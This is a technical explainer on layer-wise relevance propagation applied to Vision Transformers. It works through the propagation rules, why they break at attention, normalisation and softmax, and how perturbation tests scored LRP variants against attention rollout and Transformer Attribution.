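# Layer-wise relevance propagation for Vision Transformers and its scores in perturbation tests

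## What do relevance propagation and perturbation tests measure?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. Given an image and a class, it divides the network's score for that class among the pixels, giving each a positive or negative share. Researchers usually draw the shares as a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for the image classifiers of the time, and later work extended it to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. Perturbation tests, the usual check on such heatmaps, hide parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them and track how the network's output changes.

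### The Vision Transformer

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a model that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Many ViTs also put a class token at the front of the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts out the same for every image, and the network's layers add information from the patches to it.

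The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in ViT-B/16. The first half of a block is attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. Three linear layers compute a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holding the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ the length of a key,

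$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV.$$

Softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides the results by their sum, so that they are positive and add up to 1. Each row of $A$ therefore holds one token's attention weights, and that token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by that row. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. The second half of the block is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

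A skip connection adds each half's input to its output. Layer normalisation, usually placed before each half, subtracts the mean from a token's numbers, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last block, a linear layer turns the class token into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. LRP normally starts from the logit of the class being explained, before the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

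### Conserving the total

LRP gives the chosen logit to the output neuron as its relevance and then works backwards. Every neuron splits its relevance into messages to the neurons that feed it, and a lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it from above. The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues required the total to stay the same throughout:

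$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_p R_p^{(1)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. This equality is called the conservation property, and it puts relevance in the same units as the score. If the score is a logit of 12 and the relevances of one patch's pixels add up to 3, the patch accounts for a quarter of the score. A negative sum means the patch is evidence against the class.

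However, many different heatmaps of the same image satisfy the conservation equation, and most of them are useless. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they gave a counterexample to show that the constraints are not enough. It splits a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The relevances sum to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so an input that lowered a positive score is counted as supporting it.

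The equation also holds only approximately in real networks. Most layers add a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, and the bias absorbs part of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input relevances sum exactly to the logit only when all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check that an implementation is correct.

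Relevance propagation was originally derived for yes-or-no classifiers, where $f(x)=0$ means that the classifier is maximally uncertain and relevance explains the distance from that neutral point. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand logits, and training only pushes the right one above the others. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) expected the point of greatest uncertainty in such a network to lie at some positive value instead of zero. A heatmap that sums to the logit for "dog" therefore explains why that logit is as high as it is, which is slightly different from explaining why the network preferred "dog" to "wolf".

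### Three rules for one neuron

The constraints leave open how a neuron should split its relevance, and the propagation rules fill that gap. Write $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, that is, the input times its weight, and $z_j$ for the sum of all contributions plus the bias. The ε-rule divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

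The small constant ε keeps the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ comes close to zero.

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 2 and −1, so its output is 1. If the relevance to divide is also 1 and ε is negligible, the first input gets 2 and the second gets −1. These shares still sum to 1, but the first is twice the total. A larger ε shrinks both shares. At ε = 0.25 they are 1.6 and −0.8, and the stabiliser ε absorbs the remaining 0.2.

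Large shares of opposite sign are harmless in one neuron. In a deep network they pile up from layer to layer, and the heatmap fills with specks of positive and negative relevance that have little to do with the picture. The γ-rule damps this by giving extra weight to the contributions that agree with the neuron's output. For a neuron with positive $z_j$ it is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j,$$

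where $z^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, are the usual reference for this rule. Their version suits networks whose activations are never negative. Activations in a ViT can have either sign, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, the paper that introduced an attention-aware form of LRP, therefore use a generalised rule that boosts the negative contributions when $z_j$ is negative. In the example, γ = 1 gives the first input (2 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1.33 and the second −1/3 = −0.33.

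As γ grows without limit, the negative contributions drop out altogether. What remains is the z⁺-rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j.$$

The first input now gets all the relevance, 1, and the second gets 0. Bach and colleagues had already proposed a more general αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β. The z⁺-rule is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0.

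The rules can all be derived using deep Taylor decomposition. This method treats each neuron as a small function, picks a reference point where that function is zero or close to it, and credits each input with its distance from the reference point times its weight. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives the z⁺-rule by starting from the actual input and lowering only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero. In the example, this lowers the first input from 2 to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so their shares are 1 and 0. The other two rules correspond to other reference points.

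| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε near 0 | 2 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| z⁺-rule | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The actual input is (2, 1), so the reference point gets closer to it from the top row to the bottom. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use this picture to explain the noise. A reference point at the origin is far from any real data, so comparing the input with it is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They recommend the plain proportional rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a convolutional network (the older kind of image model, built from local filters).

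Researchers dispute how much this derivation supports LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that if the reference points stay constant in the neighbourhood of the input, the decomposition reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient, a much simpler and older method. If the reference points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any heatmap. They also found, in a small network, that a substantial number of the reference points lay outside the region around the input where the network is linear, which violates an assumption of the Taylor theorem. The derivation is still a good way to see how the rules differ, but it doesn't show that one of them is right, so choosing between them requires some test of the heatmaps they produce.

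All three rules were made for linear layers. Relevance can also pass unchanged through an activation function that acts on one number at a time, but the basic rules don't work for attention because it multiplies computed quantities by each other.

### Faithful maps and convincing maps

Explanations should be tested for faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how right a heatmap looks to a person. For example, people tend to trust a heatmap that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog, but the network may have relied on the leash or the lawn. If it relied on the lawn, a faithful heatmap would highlight the lawn, even though this would look wrong to a person.

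Samek and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object. Bach and colleagues found an example in handwritten digits. Their heatmaps for the digit 3 put strong positive relevance on blank pixels to the left of the strokes. A person asked to mark the important pixels would probably mark the ink, but the blank area is what separates a 3 from an 8. When they inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels, the network's score for 3 fell fast and the digit turned into an 8. For this reason, Bach and colleagues declined to grade heatmaps against outlines of the object.

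The opposite failure is a map that looks good but doesn't reflect the model. Sixt and Landgraf recall a 2020 analysis by Sixt and others, which examined LRP rules whose heatmaps stay the same when the weights of the network's last layer are replaced with random numbers. For these rules, each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with only positive entries, and a long product of such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank one. The rules therefore produce the same pattern regardless of the starting relevance, up to a scale factor that is removed when the heatmap is drawn. The pattern still follows edges and shapes in the image, so it can look convincing for any class. The z⁺-rule applied throughout a network is the natural example, because it never passes on a negative share.

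Sixt and Landgraf also raise a more basic worry, that this kind of evaluation is circular. Heatmaps are needed because nobody knows what the network really depends on, so there is no known correct answer to compare them with. A strange heatmap may come from a bad method or from a strange model. Perturbation tests are an attempt to get around this problem by measuring how the network's outputs change when the image is altered.

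### The perturbation test

Bach and colleagues ran the first version on their digits by flipping pixels between black and white. Samek and colleagues generalised it to colour photographs and to regions of any shape, and the procedure in use today is essentially theirs:

1. Compute a heatmap for one image and one class, and add up the relevance within each region, for instance each patch.
2. Rank the regions by relevance.
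3. Hide the first region in the ranking by overwriting it with a fill value such as zero, a mean colour or noise.
4. Run the network on the altered image and record its output for the class.
5. Hide the next region as well, record the output again, and go on until the whole image or a set fraction of it is gone.
6. Plot the recorded outputs against the number of hidden regions, compute the area under the curve, and average over many images.

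Most-relevant-first removal, also called positive perturbation, starts with the regions that the heatmap rates highest. If the heatmap is faithful, the output drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. Least-relevant-first removal, or negative perturbation, starts with the lowest-rated regions. The output should then stay high until late in the process, so a large area is good. Subtracting the first area from the second gives the perturbation gap, for which larger is better.

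As an illustration, suppose an image has four regions and the network gives its class a logit of 8.

| Regions hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Least-relevant-first | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The mean of each row serves as the area under its curve, with the horizontal axis scaled to length 1. The gap between the two areas is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. Both curves start from the intact image and end at the fully hidden one, so they differ only in between. A random ranking would have a gap near zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

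Published scores are easy to misread because the conventions vary. Samek and colleagues reported the area *over* the most-relevant-first curve, the average drop from the starting value:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets average over images. In the example, the area over the curve is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. A larger area over the curve is better, just as a smaller area under it is. Some tests instead insert regions into a blank image. This adds no new information if the insertion covers the whole image, since inserting the least relevant regions first produces the same images as hiding the most relevant first, in reverse order.

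Samek and colleagues ran the test on convolutional networks, using 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image. LRP had the largest area over the curve on all three collections, ahead of heatmaps made from plain gradients and from deconvolution, an older method of projecting activations back to the image. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than a random ranking. Several of these researchers had also invented LRP. They argued that the test does not favour their method because it uses only the ranking of regions, not conservation, and this argument seems right but incomplete.

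Achtibat and colleagues applied both removal orders to ViT-B/16 on 3,200 ImageNet images, setting hidden pixels to zero and recording the logit. Their attention-aware LRP had an area of 7.67 least-relevant-first and 1.48 most-relevant-first, a gap of 6.19. The gap is more informative than a single curve, as two of the methods they compared it with show. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a most-relevant-first area of 3.63. AtMan, which suppresses attention to individual tokens and measures the effect, had 5.57. SmoothGrad's area was lower, and so better on that test alone, but its least-relevant-first area was 3.58. Hiding what it rated unimportant did as much damage as hiding what it rated important, so its gap was about zero, while AtMan's was 0.70.

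### What the score leaves out

A perturbation test uses only the order in which a heatmap ranks the regions. In the earlier example neuron, all three rules rank the first input above the second, so they get the same perturbation score, although one shows strong counter-evidence and another shows none. The absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues rejected would assign 0.67 and 0.33 and get the same score. Differences between rules affect the test only when they accumulate over many neurons and change the ranking of the patches.

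We can check the shares for this one neuron directly by setting each input to zero. Removing the first input lowers the sum of contributions by 2, and removing the second raises it by 1, which exactly matches the shares under the ε-rule. The z⁺-rule assigns the second input no relevance, even though removing it doubles the neuron's output. The ε-rule's agreement is exact for a single linear step but does not hold in a deep network, so this example does not show that the ε-rule is more faithful in general. Achtibat and colleagues found noise to be a marked problem for ViTs, so they used the γ-rule in the linear layers outside the attention module.

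Hiding regions also produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the network's reaction to them may have little to do with how it handled the original. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes an example with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On two convolutional networks, this method produced by far the steepest initial drop in the network's score of the three methods compared. In one picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the score had mostly vanished after 10% of the pixels were removed, though the picture looked almost unchanged. The ranking had found pixels to which the network is oversensitive, much as an adversarial attack does when it makes tiny changes to an image to fool a classifier. Such a ranking can be a good explanation for someone who wants to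 know which pixels affect the output, but it doesn't show what in the picture led the network to recognise the dog. No such cases occurred with LRP in that comparison.

Samek and colleagues introduced the gap to compare ways of hiding regions while keeping the heatmap method fixed. They described it as jointly indicating the quality of the heatmap, the quality of the network's scoring function, and how well the fill removes information without adding spurious structure. A gap of 6.19 therefore describes a method on a particular network under particular test settings, and two gaps can be compared as measures of faithfulness only if the network and the settings are the same.

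## Why do the original LRP rules fail inside a Transformer?

The ε-rule takes an input's contribution to be the input times its weight, but several operations in a Transformer have no fixed weights. The usual extension replaces the weight with the derivative of the output $y_j$ with respect to the input $x_i$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i\,\dfrac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}}{y_j}\,R_j.$$

For a linear layer, this is the ε-rule with ε = 0. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows that using this formula at every layer amounts to Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the final score.

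The formula conserves relevance for an operation if raising all of its inputs by 1% also raises its output by 1%. The shares then sum to the relevance they came from. If the output rises by about 2%, they sum to twice that amount, and if it doesn't change, they sum to zero. Linear layers without a bias pass this test, but products of two computed quantities, layer normalisation and softmax fail it. Skip connections pass but cause a different problem.

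### Products count relevance twice

In the attention output $AV$, both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$ depend on the image, but the original LRP rules require one factor to be a fixed weight. Holding $V$ fixed gives the relevance of $A$, and holding $A$ fixed gives the relevance of $V$, but doing both counts the same relevance twice.

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the output, 2, has a relevance of 2. If the value is treated as a fixed weight, the attention weight contributes the whole output (0.5 × 4 = 2) and receives all the relevance. By the same reasoning, with the attention weight fixed, the value also receives 2, so the total relevance grows from 2 to 4.

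*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proved that this doubling occurs for any product of two matrices. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to the ε-rule with a small ε and to the z⁺-rule, so keeping only the positive contributions doesn't prevent the doubling.

The scores that enter the softmax are also products, of queries and keys. If the softmax passes on the attention weight's 2 units unchanged, the query and the key each receive 2 and the value still has its own 2, so the head has turned 2 units of relevance into 6. Relevance that bypasses the head through the skip connection doesn't grow, so the heatmap overstates the contribution of whatever went through attention.

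With the true derivative of the softmax, the error is less regular. Ali and colleagues analysed a whole head under the simplifying assumption that scores and tokens both average to zero under the attention weights. They obtained

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $x$ are the tokens that supply information, $x'$ the tokens that receive it, $y$ the head's outputs, $q$ the scores and $f$ the network's output. The last term is the error, which would be zero if the scores were unrelated to the content of the tokens, but the network computes the scores from the tokens. The factor of 2 comes from the query-key product, where each side receives the full amount. The covariance term can be positive or negative, so a head may receive too much or too little relevance.

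### Skip connections conserve the total but can explode

The proportional rule conserves relevance at the addition in a skip connection, but it can produce very large shares when the two inputs nearly cancel. Suppose the inputs are 101 and −100, so the output is 1, and the output's relevance is also 1. The inputs then receive shares of 101 and −100. These sum to 1, but each is about a hundred times as large in magnitude as the relevance being divided.

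Chefer and colleagues give the general form of this example. They add $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which always sum to 1, but the shares grow exponentially with $a$. The numbers above correspond to $a$ ≈ 4.6. A stabiliser does little to shrink the shares unless it is large compared with the output. Setting ε = 0.25 absorbs a fifth of the relevance and still leaves shares of 80.8 and −80.

Chefer and colleagues trace the problem to the activation functions in Transformers, which, unlike ReLU, can give negative outputs. ViT-B/16 has 24 skip connections, two in each block. At each one, LRP splits the relevance between the two branches, and the shares can be large with opposite signs. Where one branch is attention, the shares don't simply cancel further down, because that branch spreads its share over other tokens before the branches meet again.

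The severity of this problem depends on which rule assigned relevance to the sum. Under pure Gradient × Input, a neuron's relevance is its value times the gradient, so a sum near zero has little relevance to divide and the shares stay proportional to the activations. The division becomes a problem when another rule has assigned substantial relevance to a sum near zero. *HiLRP* (2026), an LRP method for Vision Transformers, uses ordinary gradient computation for skip connections, while Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares after each addition.

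### Normalisation removes almost all relevance

Layer normalisation divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. If all the numbers rise by 1%, the standard deviation does too, so the output stays the same. The shares given by the 1% test must therefore sum to zero.

A token with the three numbers 2, −1 and −1 has a mean of zero and a variance of 2, so its normalized outputs are about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If the first output had a relevance of 1 and the standard deviation were a constant, the first input would receive all of that relevance. But raising the first input also raises the standard deviation, which pulls the output back down. The true derivatives give shares of 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6.

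The missing unit goes to the bias. Approximating the normalisation by a straight line at the actual input leaves a constant term, and here that constant equals the entire output. In practice, normalisation layers add a small ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This ε has nothing to do with the one in the ε-rule. Ali and colleagues proved that with it the relevance passed on is

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

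With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the normalisation. Inside a block, the skip connection carries relevance around the normalisation. But a standard ViT also normalises the class token after the last block, where there is no skip connection, so almost all the relevance is lost before the backward pass reaches any block.

The error is easy to miss because the individual shares are not zero and still produce a heatmap. *HiLRP* describes how this happens in software. An LRP program typically replaces a model's normalisation layers with versions that follow a special rule. The image-model library timm defines variants of these layers that the program can fail to replace, and each token's relevance then sums to zero without any error message.

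Ali and colleagues also compared the sum of the input relevances with the output score in two trained Transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits represented as graphs. Under Gradient × Input, the sums for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the scores. When they treated the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, the sums followed the scores closely, and they attributed the small deviations to biases.

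They then tested the two repairs separately. Starting from a blank film review, they restored the words in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. Gradient × Input scored 0.847. Repairing only attention raised this to 0.855, repairing only normalisation to 0.907, and repairing both to 0.908. Repairing normalisation helped more than repairing attention on all nine datasets, though none of these involved a Vision Transformer.

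### Softmax is not zero when its inputs are

If all 197 scores in a row of a ViT's attention matrix are zero, softmax still gives every token a weight of 1/197. Its output therefore includes something like a built-in bias that no score accounts for. Strict conservation still requires assigning this part of the output to the scores, and Achtibat and colleagues examined three ways of doing so.

The identity rule passes each attention weight's relevance unchanged to the corresponding score. This seems to cause no problem at the softmax, but it does in the next step, which divides by the score. Suppose an attention weight has a relevance of 0.2 and its score is 0.001, the sum of two query-key contributions of 0.5 and −0.499. The contributions then receive relevances of 100 and −99.8. If the score were exactly zero, only the stabiliser would remain in the denominator.

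Spreading the bias evenly over the scores also leads to division by zero. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.269 and 0.731, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. In the straight-line approximation, the zero score contributes nothing and the other score contributes −0.197, so the bias must be 0.466 for the sum to equal the first weight, 0.269. Each score gets half of the bias, 0.233. The zero score therefore receives 0.233/0.269 = 0.87 of the relevance, and the next step divides that relevance by zero.

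A third option is to leave out the bias and rescale the remaining contributions. In this example only the contribution of −0.197 remains, so the second score receives all the relevance with a positive sign, even though raising that score lowers the first weight. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips. They instead let the bias absorb its share of the relevance, so a zero score receives none.

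They applied LRP to one answer that the language model LLaMa 2-7b gave about a text on Mount Everest. Relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ with either the identity rule or the even spread, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with the softmax rules of CP-LRP (the method of Ali and colleagues) and AttnLRP.

This is a single example, and it changed only the softmax rule. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) had combined the even spread with a rule that keeps only positive contributions, so the next division is by a sum of positive terms, which can't cancel. They reported regular patterns over test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, but no reasonable patterns when they included negative contributions. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless saw numerical instabilities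 with both Voita's and Chefer's methods in preliminary experiments and left both methods out of their comparison.

### Why Vision Transformers give noisier maps

Even rules that conserve relevance can produce noisy heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which the gradient changes so erratically from one input to the next that it resembles white noise. The term comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017).

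Balduzzi and colleagues built small networks with a single number as input and 200 neurons per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it was nearly indistinguishable from white noise. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ for $L$ layers, to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 24 layers. This happens because each neuron is switched on for only some inputs, so two inputs share a smaller fraction of the active paths as the network gets deeper. Skip connections combined with batch normalisation (a relative of layer normalisation) slow the decline to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$.

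The ε-rule has the same problem because its shares depend on the same derivatives. CP-LRP's perturbation gap on ViT-B/16 rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues replaced the ε-rule with the γ-rule in the linear layers. The ε-rule was enough for their language models, whose heatmaps had no visible noise. *HiLRP* also uses the γ-rule to reduce noise, though the rule introduces a bias towards positive evidence.

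It is unclear why results should be worse for images than for text. Depth doesn't explain it, since LLaMa 2-7b has 32 blocks and ViT-B/16 has 12. Achtibat and colleagues hypothesize that text may make models more robust because it consists of discrete units. The way the heatmaps are made may also contribute. Each word's score in a language-model heatmap is the sum of thousands of relevances, which averages out much of the noise, while an image heatmap can show every pixel separately.

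The link to shattering is partly an analogy, because Balduzzi and colleagues studied untrained networks without attention and compared gradients across different inputs rather than across the pixels of one image. They also expected shattering to decrease during training. The gain from the γ-rule shows that noise matters in ViTs, but it doesn't show that shattering is the only source of that noise.

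### How five methods treat these operations

The earliest of the five, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017), explained a recurrent translation model with attention, a predecessor of the Transformer. Ding and colleagues ignored non-linear activation functions and never discussed softmax separately, so Achtibat and colleagues assume that they used the identity rule for it. For element-wise products, they split relevance between the factors in proportion to their size. In the earlier example, this gives the attention weight 0.22 and the value 1.78. The total stays at 2, but halving one factor and doubling the other would change the shares without changing the product.

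*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied the same rules to a Transformer and stopped at the attention heads. Later methods changed the rules themselves:

| Method | Softmax | Matrix products | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Identity rule (assumed) | Proportional rule, which doubles the total if applied to both factors | None in the model |
| Voita and colleagues | Linear approximation, constant term spread evenly | z⁺-rule for both factors, which doubles the total | Linear approximation, constant term spread evenly |
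| Chefer and colleagues | Identity rule | Proportional rule for both factors, then rescaling to restore the total | Identity rule |
| Ali and colleagues | Attention weights held constant, so no relevance enters | Proportional rule for the values only, which keeps the total | Standard deviation held constant |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Linear approximation, bias absorbs part of the relevance | ε-rule with half the relevance for each factor, which keeps the total | Identity rule, equivalent to a constant standard deviation |

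## How did partial LRP and attention-weighted relevance compare with full LRP?

Partial LRP works around the problems inside a Transformer by carrying relevance from the logit back only as far as an attention layer, not to the pixels. In an early test on a ViT, it scored far better than full LRP, which continues to the image. Chefer and colleagues designed the test and released it in late 2020 along with their own method, Transformer Attribution, which multiplies relevance by gradients and combines the results from all blocks. They presented both at a conference in 2021.

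### Scoring attention heads in a translation model

Partial LRP comes from machine translation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* examines which attention heads matter in a translation Transformer. The model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has six layers of eight heads. At each step of a translation, the researchers started from the highest logit and propagated relevance back to the encoder layer being studied. They summed the relevance of each head's output neurons, normalised the sums over the heads in that layer, and averaged them over all translation steps in a set of test sentences. This gives one number per head and doesn't show which words the head drew on.

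In every layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the others. Ranking the heads by relevance gave mostly the same order as a simpler measure, the share of attention that a head typically gives to a single word. The clear exception was the top-ranked head in the first layer, which had a low share but tended to point to the rarest words in the sentence.

The researchers pruned heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. They did not use LRP scores to choose which heads to remove, although Chefer and colleagues later wrote that the scores served to prune less relevant heads. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were the last to be removed,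 and LRP had ranked many of them highly. This supports the LRP ranking only indirectly, because the researchers tracked the roles of the surviving heads and not their relevance scores.

### From one number per head to one number per patch

Chefer and colleagues turned partial LRP into a heatmap method so that they could compare it with their own. For ViT-B/16, the steps are:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and propagate it, using ordinary LRP rules, to the attention weights of the last block.
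2. Average the resulting relevance matrices over the block's 12 heads.
3. Take the class token's row and drop the entry for the class token itself, which leaves 196 values.
4. Arrange the values in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values.

Their appendix doesn't mention the averaging over heads, but the follow-up paper *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) does. The translation study kept the heads separate and summed over everything else, while the heatmap averages over the heads and keeps the patches separate.

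Using only the class token's row loses nothing in the last block, because the classifier uses only the class token and the other rows can't affect the logit. However, partial LRP assigns all of a token's relevance to its original patch, even though the token has passed through eleven earlier attention layers and may hold information from anywhere in the image.

### How Transformer Attribution combines the blocks

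Transformer Attribution propagates relevance through all the blocks and records it at the attention weights of each one. In linear layers, relevance follows only the non-negative contributions. Skip connections and matrix products use the proportional rule, followed by a normalisation. If the two inputs of such an operation receive total relevances $S_u$ and $S_v$, and the relevance to divide is $R$, the normalisation rescales the totals to

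$$\bar S_u=\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R,\qquad \bar S_v=\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,R.$$

In the earlier product example, the attention weight and the value now receive 1 unit each instead of 2. In the skip-connection example, the shares of 101 and −100 become 0.502 and 0.498. The totals are correct and the shares are small, but the negative share has become positive. When $R$ is positive, the normalisation flips the sign of every relevance in a branch whose total is negative, so evidence against the class can turn into evidence for it.

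For each block $b$, the method then combines the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights with $\nabla A^{(b)}$, the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right].$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The last step multiplies the matrices of all $B$ blocks, with block 1 being the one nearest the output:

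$$C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}.$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, enlarged in the same way as for partial LRP.

Two blocks are enough to show what the product does. With $M_b$ for the matrix added to the identity in block $b$,

$$(I+M_1)(I+M_2)=I+M_1+M_2+M_1M_2.$$

The class token's row of $M_1$ gives how much it drew from each token in the last block, and $M_2$ does the same for the block before. The term $M_1M_2$ covers two-step routes, where the class token drew on a token that had drawn on another patch. By including such terms, the full product accounts for some of the mixing that partial LRP leaves out. With 12 blocks, it expands into 4,096 terms, one for each combination of blocks in which information moves between tokens.

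Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, has the same structure but uses the plain attention weights:

$$\hat A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}.$$

Rollout needs no backward pass and gives the same map for every class. It can't distinguish attention that raises the class score from attention that lowers it, so it adds contributions that should cancel. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes rollout as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. Repeated averaging also tends to even out differences between tokens. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of heatmap methods, rollout was very stable on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat.

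### The 2021 test

Chefer and colleagues ran both removal orders with ViT-B on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's highest-scoring class was correct. The areas under the accuracy curves, with maps for the predicted class, were:

| Method | Most-relevant-first (lower is better) | Least-relevant-first (higher is better) | Gap |
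|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| Last-block attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |

Grad-CAM, a method developed for convolutional networks, weights internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the attention maps of the last block.

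Full LRP did hardly better than a random order would. Partial LRP did far better, but it did not clearly beat rollout, which uses no relevance. Partial LRP was 0.41 points ahead of rollout when the most relevant parts of the image were removed first, and 2.61 points behind when the least relevant were removed first.

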